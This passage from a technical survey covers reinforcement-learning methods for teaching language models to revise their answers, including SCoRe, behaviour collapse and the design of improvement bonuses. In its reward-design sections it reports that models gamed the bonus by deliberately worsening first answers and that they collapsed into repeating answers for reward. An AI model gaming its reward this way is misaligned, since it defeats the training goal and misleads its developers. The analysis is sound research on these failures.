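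where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to teach a model first whether to revise its answer and then how. After its first answer, the model produces either the usual end-of-text token or a new token that begins a revision. The first stage of training teaches it to prefer ending after a right answer and revising after a wrong one. In the second stage, the preferred continuation of a wrong answer is the revision token followed by the reference solution. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B reached 28.1% accuracy with the two stages in sequence and 22.6% when it trained on the second-stage pairs from the start. Training only by imitating the preferred texts, without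 the DPO term, lowered accuracy by 10.3%.

The gain over simpler training was modest, since fine-tuning on the reference solutions plus the model's own correct answers gave 26.2%. Lee and colleagues also report that revising beat starting over whenever the model asked for a revision. However, they sampled the fresh answers at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness, and decoded the revisions greedily, which may account for part of the advantage.

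Preferences can also apply to single steps of a solution. SFS-DPO, the method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), trains a model first to prefer right steps over wrong ones, then to find and fix a faulty step. In one example, a custodian has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each, and the question asks what percentage of the working day is spent cleaning. The trained model divides the 20 hours of cleaning by 8, gets 250%, and flags this as impossible. It twice attributes the error to the multiplication by 100 before it corrects the working time to 40 hours over five days, which gives 50%. Before this training, the model also flags the figure as impossible but keeps repeating it.

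Averaged over seven models, SFS-DPO added 1.11 points on MATH and 0.69 on GSM8K, with smaller gains on the more recent models. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 51.0% on MATH against 48.7% for S2R, which the comparison treats as a supervised method, even though it caught 33.2% of errors and S2R caught 54.6%. The proposed explanation is that the model revises more selectively. However, better first-pass reasoning would also produce these figures, and the published comparison doesn't report how often correct answers were flagged as wrong, which could distinguish the two explanations. Skipping the first stage lowered one Qwen2 7B model's MATH score from 55.6% to 53.1%, so reasoning practice clearly contributes.

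Supervised training can stop once the model reliably follows the format and some of its revisions both differ from the first answer and succeed, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces. Some small models need this training first. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, barely edited its own code, and reinforcement learning on it broke down. Cho and colleagues paired its first answers with second answers from Gemini and deliberately overfitted the model to these examples. Reinforcement learning then ran without breaking down.

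Continuing to imitate past that point gives worse results than reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues trained a model with the first stage of their reinforcement learning, then replaced the second stage with STaR. Its second attempts reached 58.4% on MATH, compared with 64.4% when both stages used reinforcement learning, and its net gain was 2.2 points instead of 4.4.

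## Why rewarding the second answer can leave it unchanged

Supervised fine-tuning tended to produce models that seldom changed their answers. Reinforcement learning seems like it should fix this, because a model gets no reward for repeating a wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues tested the simplest version by giving the model two attempts at each problem and updating it only on the second. They expected the net gain between attempts to grow.

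Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon stopped proposing different answers on its second attempt. This is called behaviour collapse, where training ends with a model that repeats its first answer or makes only trivial edits to it.

The first attempt improved because the same parameters produce both attempts. The input to the second attempt includes the problem, so an update that makes a correct solution more likely on the second attempt also makes it more likely when the model sees the problem alone. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes code to reproduce charts. They updated it only on second attempts, and its first attempts also improved.

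### Two policies with the same reward

Kumar and colleagues point out that at least two strategies can do equally well on the training problems. A model can learn to improve its first answer, or it can learn to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it. An invented example with 100 problems shows the tie:

| | Answer well, then repeat | Answer, then improve |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts right | 80 | 60 |
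| Wrong answers repaired | 0 | 22 |
| Right answers broken | 0 | 2 |
| Second attempts right | 80 | 80 |
| Average reward, second attempt only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average reward, both attempts added | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Net gain | 0 points | +20 points |

A model can reach a correct second answer by fixing a wrong first answer, or by answering correctly the first time and repeating itself. Rewarding only the second answer does not favour either policy. Adding a reward for the first answer favours repeating, because only that policy also gets the first answer right.

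Both better first answers and the strategy of improving them carry over to new problems, though Kumar and colleagues argue that only the strategy does. When they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on single attempts, its first-attempt accuracy on the 500 MATH test problems rose from 52.6% to 61.8%. But it did not learn to repair the errors that remained, and its accuracy fell to 59.4% when it revised its answers.

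### Why training reaches repetition first

A tie doesn't explain why training ends in repetition. Suppose the model keeps its first answer with probability $k$ and otherwise revises it. Let $a$ be its first-attempt accuracy and $\Delta$ the net gain it would get by revising every answer. Its average reward on the second attempt is then

$$a + (1-k)\,\Delta$$

While $\Delta$ is negative, raising $k$ increases the model's reward. Before training, Gemini's second attempts scored 11.2 points below its first ones. Copying every first answer would have closed this gap without correcting any mistakes.

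Learning to revise an answer well is harder than learning to repeat it, because the model has to find its errors, fix them and leave its right answers alone. Revising also gets harder as the model's first answers improve.

The factor $(1-k)$ also shrinks the reward for revising better. If the model keeps half its answers, raising $\Delta$ by 10 points adds 5 points to the average reward. If it keeps 99% of them, the same improvement adds 0.1 points. In 1,000 exchanges, a model whose first answer is right 60% of the time and who keeps 99% of its answers revises about four wrong ones. If it repairs a fifth of the wrong answers it revises, that is fewer than one successful repair. Training can still make a repeated wrong answer less likely, but it has almost no successful revisions to reinforce.

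The formula assumes that the model decides whether to revise without knowing whether its first answer is right. A model that could recognise its errors would get more reward by keeping right answers and revising wrong ones. Repeating the first answer is therefore not the best possible policy, but a model can learn it without first learning how to correct errors.

Tang and colleagues found this pattern in their chart model, even though it received its rendered chart or an error message before the second attempt. After supervised training on two-attempt examples, the model repeated its code in only 2.3% of cases, but its revisions lowered the scores of charts that had already rendered by an average of 0.54 points out of 100. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final score, it repeated its code in 46.9% of cases. It still fixed some code that crashed, and the share of programs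 that ran rose from 91.8% to 95.2% between attempts.

In that run, the exchanges sampled in each group had different first answers, so much of the variation in reward could come from the first attempt. Tang and colleagues also tried giving every exchange in a group the same first answer, so that only the revisions differed, and updating the model only on those revisions. The model trained this way repeated its code in 16.8% of cases, and its revisions raised the scores of rendered charts by an average of 0.72 points.

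Reinforcement learning can also make a model repeat itself by making its answers less varied. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, describe this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a problem are identical:

$$\sum_y q(y|x)^2$$

Suppose a model ignores its first attempt and draws its second answer from the same probabilities. If it divides its probability evenly between two answers, it repeats itself half the time. If it gives one answer a probability of 90% and the other 10%, it repeats itself 82% of the time. Liu and colleagues trained a model on single attempts and then told it to try again after each wrong answer. On nearly 70% of the problems that it failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

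### The same problem in meta-learning

Kumar and colleagues compare collapse to a known failure in meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. Yin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* that a model may learn to solve all the training tasks without using the examples.

In one illustration, each task concerns a single object. The model is given a few photographs labelled with the object's rotation and has to predict the rotation in another photograph. A large enough network can memorise the reference position of every training object and ignore the labelled photographs. It then does well in training but fails on a new object, because that object's reference position can be learned only from its labelled photographs.

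This can happen when the tasks are not "mutually exclusive", meaning one model can solve them all without the examples. (Kumar and colleagues reverse this condition.) In image classification, researchers can prevent it by shuffling the class labels from task to task, so that the model has to use the examples to learn what each label means.

In self-correction, the first attempt takes the place of the examples. A mathematics problem has the same right answer whatever the first attempt was, so a model can solve every training problem without learning to use its earlier work. Self-correction has no obvious equivalent to shuffling. The comparison is imperfect because memorised positions are useless for a new object, whereas a model that has learned to give better first answers also does better on new problems.

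### Collapse in other models

A newer vision-language model, which answers questions about images, behaved similarly. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write both attempts in one response, separated by a marker. They taught it the format with supervised examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward a correct final answer. The answers before and after the marker were almost equally accurate throughout training.

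Ding and colleagues attribute unchanged second answers to a shortage of successful corrections. They added "Wait" after the answers of a version of the model that had already been through standard reinforcement learning. It changed only 0.3% of all answers from wrong to right, and 0.2% from right to wrong. Even with a training prompt that encouraged self-correction, fewer than 1% of responses contained a successful correction.

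Small models can start out repeating their first answer almost unchanged. Cho and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no training in self-correction, to revise its answers and found that 93% of its failed revisions were near-copies. In a follow-up on Llama 3.2 1B, they found that 99% of failed revisions contained no edits.

The measurement leaves out correct second answers so that it doesn't count programs the model was right to keep. Qwen got 277 of 500 second programs wrong, and about 258 of those were almost unchanged from its first attempt. When Cho and colleagues trained the model with a reward that depended only on the second program, the second attempt still closely followed the first, and the model did not learn to correct itself.

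### When an unchanged answer is the right one

A model should keep a right answer, and it loses nothing by keeping a wrong one if every alternative it could write is also wrong. Collapse is a problem when the model repeats mistakes that it has some ability to fix. One way to check for this is to have the model solve the same problems again from scratch. If it sometimes succeeds on problems where its revisions almost never do, repetition is probably lowering its accuracy.

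The answer-change ratio can fall without collapse. A perfect reviser changes all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, so if its first-attempt accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its answer-change ratio should fall from 50% to 20%. A model may also change fewer answers because it has become more consistent. Comparing independent first attempts helps to distinguish consistency from copying. If two independent first attempts differ on 25% of problems but the first and second attempts differ on only 3%, the model is anchoring on its earlier answer.

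*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) uses a more specific measurement, the repeated-error rate. This is the share of wrong answers that the model follows with the same wrong answer, so right answers that it keeps don't affect it. Several measurements together give a clearer picture than any one of them:

| Measurement during training | Better judgement | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain | Grows, or holds up as first answers improve | Stays near zero while both accuracies rise |
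| Break rate | Falls | Falls |
| Repair rate | Holds steady or rises | Falls along with the break rate |
| Repeated-error rate | Holds steady or falls | Rises |
| Edit-distance ratio on wrong answers | Still shows substantial edits | Bunches near zero |

The break rate looks equally good in both columns. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, found the opposite bias in models that faced an argument against their answer. Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 84.1% of the time when it was wrong and its challenger right, but only 53.3% of the time when it was right and the challenger wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng conclude that it gave way almost regardless of who was right. The 84.1% figure alone would therefore overstate its judgement. A collapsed model has the reverse record because it keeps nearly all its answers, right or wrong.

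### Collapse is not inevitable

Plain two-attempt training does not always remove the net gain. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, tracked the answer-change ratio while training Qwen2.5-1.5B this way and saw it drop sharply. Even so, the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 62.1% on the first attempt to 64.0% on the second. They also trained two larger models, and trained each of the three on single attempts for comparison. The net gains, in percentage points, were:

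| Model and test | Before training | Trained on one attempt | Trained on two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | −0.8 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four tests | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.1 |

Training on a single attempt also produced a gain of 0.8 points in the two Qwen models, so part of their gain did not depend on training over two attempts. The second attempt added between 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.1 for Llama. Jiang and colleagues averaged results over 32 responses to each problem, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

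Two differences might explain why these models kept a gain when Kumar and colleagues' model did not improve its own. These models began with net gains close to zero, so they could improve much less by repeating their first answers than Gemini could, which began at −11.2. Jiang and colleagues also selected the checkpoint with the best validation score, which may have come before the worst of the collapse. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

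Preventing collapse helped some models more than others. Jiang and colleagues reimplemented SCoRe, which uses two training stages to keep the model from repeating its first answer as its second. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SCoRe's net gain was 2.0 points, almost the same as with plain training. On Qwen2.5-7B, it was 2.6 points, compared with 1.1 for plain training.

Cho and colleagues took another approach, sampling the first answers in advance and training only the second, so the model could not increase its reward during training by improving its first answers. On programming problems, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B scored 36.4% on the first attempt and 55.4% on the second. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 2.2 points, and Llama 3.2 1B lost 0.2.

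The 19-point gain for DeepSeek-Coder is probably partly due to weak first attempts, since the same model reached 48.2% on its first attempt when Cho and colleagues trained both attempts. Llama's result is consistent with how rarely it edited its answers before training, which left reinforcement learning few edits to reinforce.

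## SCoRe: two training stages that keep the attempts apart

In September 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), a method designed to prevent behaviour collapse. It trains a single model in two stages. Stage I rewards only the second attempt and holds the first close to what the base model would write. Stage II trains both attempts and adds an improvement bonus, an extra reward proportional to the second attempt's score minus the first's. To the team's knowledge, no earlier method had produced a significantly positive net gain in intrinsic self-correction. Researchers have since rebuilt SCoRe in several studies to compare it with their own methods.

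### Stage I: holding the first attempt still

With $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ again standing for the two attempts at problem $x$, Stage I maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{r}(\hat{y}_2,y^*) - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\hat{r}(\hat{y}_2,y^*)$ is 1 if the second attempt matches the reference answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The KL term measures how far the model's first attempts have moved from those of the base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta_2$ sets the strength of this penalty. The formula does not include the first attempt's score. A weaker KL penalty, with weight $\beta_1$, applies to both attempts, but the published formula leaves it out for clarity.

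In the mathematics runs, $\beta_2$ was 0.1 and $\beta_1$ was 0.01. If training has made every token of a 200-token first answer 5% more probable than it was in the base model, the logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole answer is $200\times\ln 1.05$, or about 9.8. A weight of 0.1 makes the penalty 0.98, nearly the whole reward for a correct second answer, while a weight of 0.01 makes it only 0.098.

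Stage I keeps the model's first answers about as accurate as the base model's, which limits the reward it can get by copying them. The base Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of the MATH test problems right, so any reward above that level has to come from second answers that differ from the first. Early in training, copying can still bring more reward than revising, because Gemini's revisions initially lowered its accuracy.

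Stage I kept the model proposing different second answers, which it soon stopped doing under plain two-attempt training. Kumar and colleagues cite this finding to defend holding back the first attempt, which they acknowledge may look wasteful.

### Stage II: training both attempts

Stage II starts from the Stage I model and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{2}\hat{r}(\hat{y}_i,y^*) - \beta_1 D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x_i)\big)\Big]$$

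where $x_1$ is the problem alone and $x_2$ is the problem followed by the first attempt and the instruction. The strong penalty on the first attempt is gone, so that attempt can now improve. By itself this objective could still lead to copying, so the second attempt's reward also includes the improvement bonus

$$\alpha\,\big(\hat{r}(\hat{y}_2,y^*)-\hat{r}(\hat{y}_1,y^*)\big)$$

With $\alpha=10$, a second attempt that corrects a wrong answer earns a reward of 11, and one that changes a right answer to a wrong one earns −10. If both attempts are right, the second earns 1, and if both are wrong, it earns 0.

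SCoRe uses turn-wise credit, reinforcing each attempt only with the reward given at that attempt. The bonus therefore affects only the second attempt's tokens. The updates use REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a form of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each sample is the average reward of the other samples for the same problem.

The main settings were:

| Setting | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
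| Training problems | MATH | MBPP |
| Training steps | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Batch size | 512 | 128 |
| Learning rate (Adam optimiser) | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bonus weight $\alpha$ | 10 | 10 |
| KL weight on both attempts $\beta_1$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stage I weight on the first attempt $\beta_2$ | 0.1 | 0.25 |

MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems with tests. For mathematics, the team added 4,500 of MATH's test problems to the training set and kept the other 500 for testing.

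SCoRe has two optional refinements. The training program can adjust $\beta_2$ as it runs to keep the penalty and the reward at similar sizes. It can also supply extra first attempts sampled from the base model, which trains the model to revise a wider range of answers. Kumar and colleagues found these extra attempts especially useful in Stage II when training data was limited.

### Results on mathematics and code

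The counts in this table follow from the published percentages. HumanEval's 164 problems played no part in training.

| | MATH, base model | MATH, SCoRe | HumanEval, base model | HumanEval, SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 52.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Second attempt | 41.4% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| Net gain (points) | −11.2 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +12.2 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 23 of 237 | 29 of 200 | 13 of 76 | 25 of 78 |
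| Right answers broken | 79 of 263 | 7 of 300 | 8 of 88 | 5 of 86 |

McNemar's $z$ is about 3.7 for SCoRe on both tests, so chance is unlikely to explain either net gain. On MATH's two easiest levels, the trained model changed no right answers to wrong ones, and on the three harder levels it corrected more answers than it spoiled, by similar margins.

One HumanEval problem is to write a function that counts the even and odd digits of an integer. The SCoRe-trained model's first program converts the number to text and turns each character back into a digit, so it crashes on the minus sign of −12. Its second program differs only in taking the absolute value first. The same training produced the correction in the remainder problem described earlier. Kumar and colleagues observe that the trained model is especially good at fixing slips in computation and tends to write out more steps when it does.

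Some repairs reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. In another published example, a polynomial has distinct integer roots that must multiply to 33 or −33, and the problem asks for the smallest possible size of one coefficient. The first attempt gives 2 and the second gives the correct answer, 14, but the second attempt considers the roots −11, −3, −1, 1 and 3, whose product is −99. The checker tests only the final answer, so it counts this as a full repair.

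### Where the 15.6 points come from

The paper's abstract reports that SCoRe improves self-correction on MATH by 15.6%. The figure is a difference between two net gains, 4.4 − (−11.2), measured in percentage points. It breaks down as follows:

- Broken answers fell from 15.8% of all problems to 1.4%, which contributes 14.4 points.
- Repaired answers rose from 4.6% to 5.8%, which contributes 1.2 points.

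More than nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from leaving correct answers unchanged. Repeating every first answer would alone have produced 11.2 of the 15.6 points.

The 1.2 points understate how much better the model became at repair, because its stronger first attempts left fewer wrong answers to fix. The repair rate rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. At the old rate, the model would have repaired about 19 of SCoRe's 200 wrong first answers, but it repaired 29. Similarly, at the old rate it would have broken about 90 of SCoRe's correct first answers, but it broke 7. Even after this adjustment, about 90% of the improvement comes from breaking fewer correct answers.

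On code, by contrast, most of the extra gain came from repairing wrong programs. SCoRe repaired 12 more programs on HumanEval than the base model did and broke 3 fewer correct ones, so its net gain was 15 programs larger. The repair rate nearly doubled, from 17% to 32%. This is better evidence that the training can teach correction, although the test is small.

Some of the 12.2-point gain on HumanEval may come from the model's unfamiliarity with the format of the first prompt. During training on MBPP, the first-attempt prompt included three worked examples, but the HumanEval prompt had none. The instruction before the second attempt was the same as in training.

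For choosing a training method, it is more useful to compare SCoRe's second attempt with the first attempt of a model trained only to answer once. On MATH, these scored 64.4% and 61.8%, a difference of 13 problems out of 500. If the scores came from two separate samples of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. A paired test could be more precise, but it requires results for each problem, and only totals were published. SCoRe also has to write two answers to reach its score. Kumar and colleagues don't report the same comparison for code.

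### Which parts of the method matter

The team retrained the model on MATH with one part of the method changed at a time. The conference version of the paper by Kumar and colleagues adds the last row below:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
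| No improvement bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| No first attempts from the current model | 60.4% | 60.6% | +0.2 |

Stage I and the bonus each kept at least half of the net gain when the other was removed. Removing Stage I reduced the gain by 11 problems out of 500, and removing the bonus reduced it by 9. The table gives one figure for each version and no measure of how much results vary between training runs, so the ranking of the two safeguards could easily change in another run.

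The last row shows a larger effect, with almost all of the net gain disappearing when the model did not train on its own current first attempts. This agrees with the team's finding that, in supervised training, practice on old mistakes transferred poorly to new ones. Saved first attempts from the base model can usefully supplement fresh ones, but on this evidence they are a poor substitute.

### A smaller model and a third attempt

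Kumar and colleagues could not release their trained Gemini models, so they added a run on Gemma 2 2B, a small model that anyone can download. They also extended the method to three attempts by splitting Stage I. The first part trains the second attempt while holding the first near the base model. The second part trains the third attempt while holding the first two near the model that came out of the first part. Accuracy on MATH after each step was:

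| Training completed | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| Stage I, second attempt | 17.6% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| Stage I, third attempt | 16.6% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| Stage II | 23.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

Before Stage II, the third attempt was 6.6 points more accurate than the first. Stage II then raised the first attempt's accuracy by 6.4 points and the third's by only 0.8. The final model does nearly as well in one attempt as it previously did in three, which is useful in practice. But its second attempt is now a net one point more accurate than its first. On this model, Stage II mostly moved the improvement into the first answer, although its bonus is meant to favour correction.

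The Gemma results also show how well the KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the base model's. It worked on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy went from 16.8% to 17.6% in the first part of Stage I. On Functional MATH, a variant of the benchmark not used in training, first-attempt accuracy fell from 21.4% to 17.5%. The second attempt gained 2.8 points, reaching 20.3%, but this was still below the base model's first attempt. After Stage II, the model scored 23.4% on the first attempt and 25.7% on the second, so the full procedure did improve on the base model.

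### Rebuilding SCoRe on open models

Jiang and colleagues wrote their own version because no official code was public. They compared it with plain two-attempt training on three models, giving these accuracies on the first and second attempts:

| Model and test | Plain two-attempt training | SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 62.1% → 64.0% | 61.9% → 63.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 33.3% → 35.4% | 32.0% → 35.2% |
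| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four tests | 35.8% → 36.9% | 34.8% → 37.4% |

SCoRe produces larger net gains than plain training on the two larger models, but much of the difference comes from less accurate first attempts. With Llama, all of it does, since SCoRe's second attempts were slightly less accurate than those from plain training. With Qwen2.5-7B, SCoRe's net gain is 1.5 points larger, of which 1.0 comes from a less accurate first attempt and 0.5 from a more accurate second one.

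Jiang and colleagues did not replicate SCoRe exactly. They used PPO instead of REINFORCE and set the bonus weight to 1, after finding that 5 and 10 worked no better. Their settings list a KL coefficient of 0 and no separate weight for the first attempt, so it is unclear how closely their Stage I followed the original. Their models also had a smaller deficit to make up than Gemini. The comparison is still evidence that many models can get most of the benefit from plain training.

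They also asked the trained models to judge their own answers. After SCoRe, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 74.6% of its right answers, up from 57.8%, but rejected only 15.2% of its wrong ones, up from 14.3%. Like Gemini's results on MATH, this suggests more progress in keeping right answers than in finding mistakes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted only 14.3% of its right answers and rejected 0.4% of its wrong ones. Since both rates are so low, it probably often gave no readable verdict.

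Cho and colleagues had more trouble when they ran Stage I on two small models learning to write code. Training broke down on both. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the penalty on the first attempt grew extremely large and the reward fell to zero. They attribute this to how seldom the model edited its programs. Stage I requires the model to change its second program while preserving the first. When the two are nearly identical, an update that changes the second also changes the first, so the penalty discourages both changes.

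Two further runs support this explanation. In one, training stayed stable without the penalty. In the other, it stayed stable with the penalty at 0.25, SCoRe's value for code, when it started from the version of Qwen overfitted to examples with real edits. However, the overfitting may have changed more than how often the model edited.

Their formula also compares the probability of the model's first answer with that of a separate answer from the reference model, whereas the original compares the two models' probabilities over the same answers. If their code follows the formula as written, the penalty could have grown for reasons unrelated to SCoRe.

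Llama 3.2 1B broke down even without the penalty, so overlap between the two answers can't be the whole explanation. Cho and colleagues suspect the all-or-nothing reward. A small model that rarely passes every test gets a reward of 0 on almost every attempt, so the rewards provide little information about which attempts were closer to correct.

Abbasloo and Cheng included SCoRe in their test of how models respond to arguments against their answers. SCoRe made first answers more accurate, but the trained models gave up right answers under challenge at close to the rate of the untrained ones. Across eleven strong challengers, the untrained models gave up right answers 17% to 61% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 25% to 83% of the time with Gemma 2 9B. SCoRe's training includes no outside input such as a counter-argument. On MATH, it mainly stopped Gemini from abandoning right answers when asked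 neutrally to look again. If these newer models also learned to keep right answers in that situation, the effect did not extend to requests that came with an argument.

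## Designing the reward for improvement between attempts

SCoRe gives a bonus for a second answer that improves on the first, because rewarding correctness alone let the model repeat its first answer. But a model can also earn this bonus by making its first answer worse, which Cho and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Abbasloo and Cheng all saw in training. The risk depends on the reward for each outcome and on which attempt is credited with it.

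### What each outcome pays

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the scores of the two attempts, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A reward for the whole exchange is then defined by four numbers, one for each combination of right and wrong. These numbers vary across three published designs.

Cho and colleagues trained small models to correct code with a method called CoCoS. Its reward is $r_2-(1-\gamma)r_1$, and they set $\gamma$ to 0.5.

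In *SRPO*, Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to write a solution, a reflection and a second solution in one response. A correct first solution receives a reward of 0.5. The reflection adds 0.5 if it corrects a wrong answer and 0.25 if it keeps a correct one, and subtracts 0.25 if it changes a correct one to a wrong one.

In Abbasloo and Cheng's Self-Disagreement method, the model answers, argues against its answer, and then gives a final answer. A correct first answer earns a reward of 1. A correct final answer also earns 1, or 2 if the first answer and the counter-argument were both wrong. The model loses 0.5 if it abandons a correct answer, or if its final answer is wrong after the counter-argument had the correct one.

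| Reward for the exchange | Wrong, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both scores added | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Improvement only, $r_2-r_1$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both scores plus a bonus with $\alpha=10$ | 0 | 11 | −9 | 2 |
| Cho and colleagues, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wan and colleagues | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
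| Abbasloo and Cheng | 0 or −0.5 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

(The last two rows leave out payments for format, length and judging the counter-argument.)

Wan and colleagues' four rewards equal $0.25r_1+0.5r_2$, a weighted sum of the two scores in which the second counts double. In three rows (improvement only, the bonus with $\alpha=10$, and CoCoS), repairing a mistake earns more reward than being right both times. Whether that encourages the model to make mistakes depends on how the training algorithm distributes the reward.

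### The bonus under turn-wise credit

In SCoRe, the second attempt's reward reinforces only the second attempt. With the improvement bonus, that reward is

$$r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)=(1+\alpha)\,r_2-\alpha\,r_1$$

The effect of the bonus follows from a short derivation that Kumar and colleagues don't give. The first score is already fixed when the model begins its second attempt, so $-\alpha r_1$ is a constant at that point. It acts like the baseline in REINFORCE and drops out on average. The expected update for the second attempt is therefore

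$$(1+\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_2\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_2|x_2)\big]$$

This is the update for rewarding the second answer alone, multiplied by $1+\alpha$.

With $\alpha=10$, the bonus raises the difference in reward between a right and a wrong second answer from 1 to 11, whether the first answer was right or wrong. After a wrong first answer, a right second answer earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. After a right first answer, they earn 1 and −10. Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as a heavy penalty for turning a right answer into a wrong one, and the model does get −10 for doing so. But the average update depends on the difference in reward, so the bonus strengthens the incentive to get the second answer right equally in both cases.

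Scaling up the second attempt's reward can still change what the model learns. Both attempts use the same parameters, and the second now has 11 times as much influence on them relative to the first. The KL penalty on the second attempt also matters less, because a weight of 0.01 against a reward of 11 has the same effect as a weight of about 0.0009 against a reward of 1. Either change might explain why SCoRe's second attempts reached 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without it. Multiplying the second score by 11 without subtracting the first would test this, but Kumar and colleagues don't report such a run.

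The term $-\alpha r_1$ also adds noise, because it cancels only over many samples. Suppose the model samples four exchanges for one problem. In one, both answers are right, which earns 1 at the second attempt. In each of the other three, the model corrects a wrong first answer and earns 11. The leave-one-out baseline for the first exchange is 11, so its correct second answer gets an advantage of −10. If that answer had been wrong, the advantage would have been −21. The correct answer still scores 11 higher than the wrong one, but this update makes it less likely. The derivation is only approximate for algorithms such as GRPO that also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, because this changes the size of the updates.

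Jiang and colleagues tested the bonus in PAG, where the model checks its first answer and revises only if it judges the answer wrong. PAG also uses turn-wise credit. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored:

| Training | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, shared normalisation | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Bonus, shared normalisation | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| No bonus, separate normalisation | 61.8% | 64.7% |
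| Bonus, separate normalisation | 62.2% | 65.2% |

Normalisation here rescales the advantages to a common average and spread. PPO usually does this across a whole batch, which in PAG mixes answers with checks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the checks dilute the bonus and that rescaling answers and checks separately restores its effect. That is plausible, but the final scores span only 0.8 points and the table has one figure per setting. The results support a small effect at most, as expected if the bonus mainly rescales a reward that the algorithm then rescales again.

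### The bonus under whole-trajectory credit

The first score stops being a constant when the total reward reinforces both attempts, because the model can then change it to earn more. The total is

$$r_1+r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)=(1-\alpha)\,r_1+(1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

For any $\alpha$ above 1, a right first answer lowers the total reward if the second answer stays the same. With $\alpha=10$, the total is 2 when both answers are right and 11 when the second corrects a wrong first answer.

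A classic result in reinforcement learning explains what goes wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied extra rewards that guide a learner towards its goal. They proved that such rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they equal the change in some "potential" assigned to each state:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the potential, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future reward. Any other form of extra reward may let a worse policy earn the most reward.

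The improvement bonus resembles this formula. Let the potential be $\alpha$ times the score of the latest answer, and zero before the first answer and after the exchange ends. With no discount, the full scheme adds $\alpha r_1$ to the reward for the first attempt, $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$ for the second and $-\alpha r_2$ at the end. These terms sum to zero, so they can't change which policy gets the highest total reward. The improvement bonus includes only the second term. Under whole-trajectory credit, that term changes the total reward, so the guarantee no longer applies.

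Restoring the missing reward term for the first attempt gives a total of $r_1+(1+\alpha)r_2$, which never penalises a right first answer. Restoring both missing terms would also avoid this penalty, but it would not help against behaviour collapse, because every policy would receive the same total reward as before. A model that answers well and then repeats its answer would still do as well as one that corrects its mistakes.

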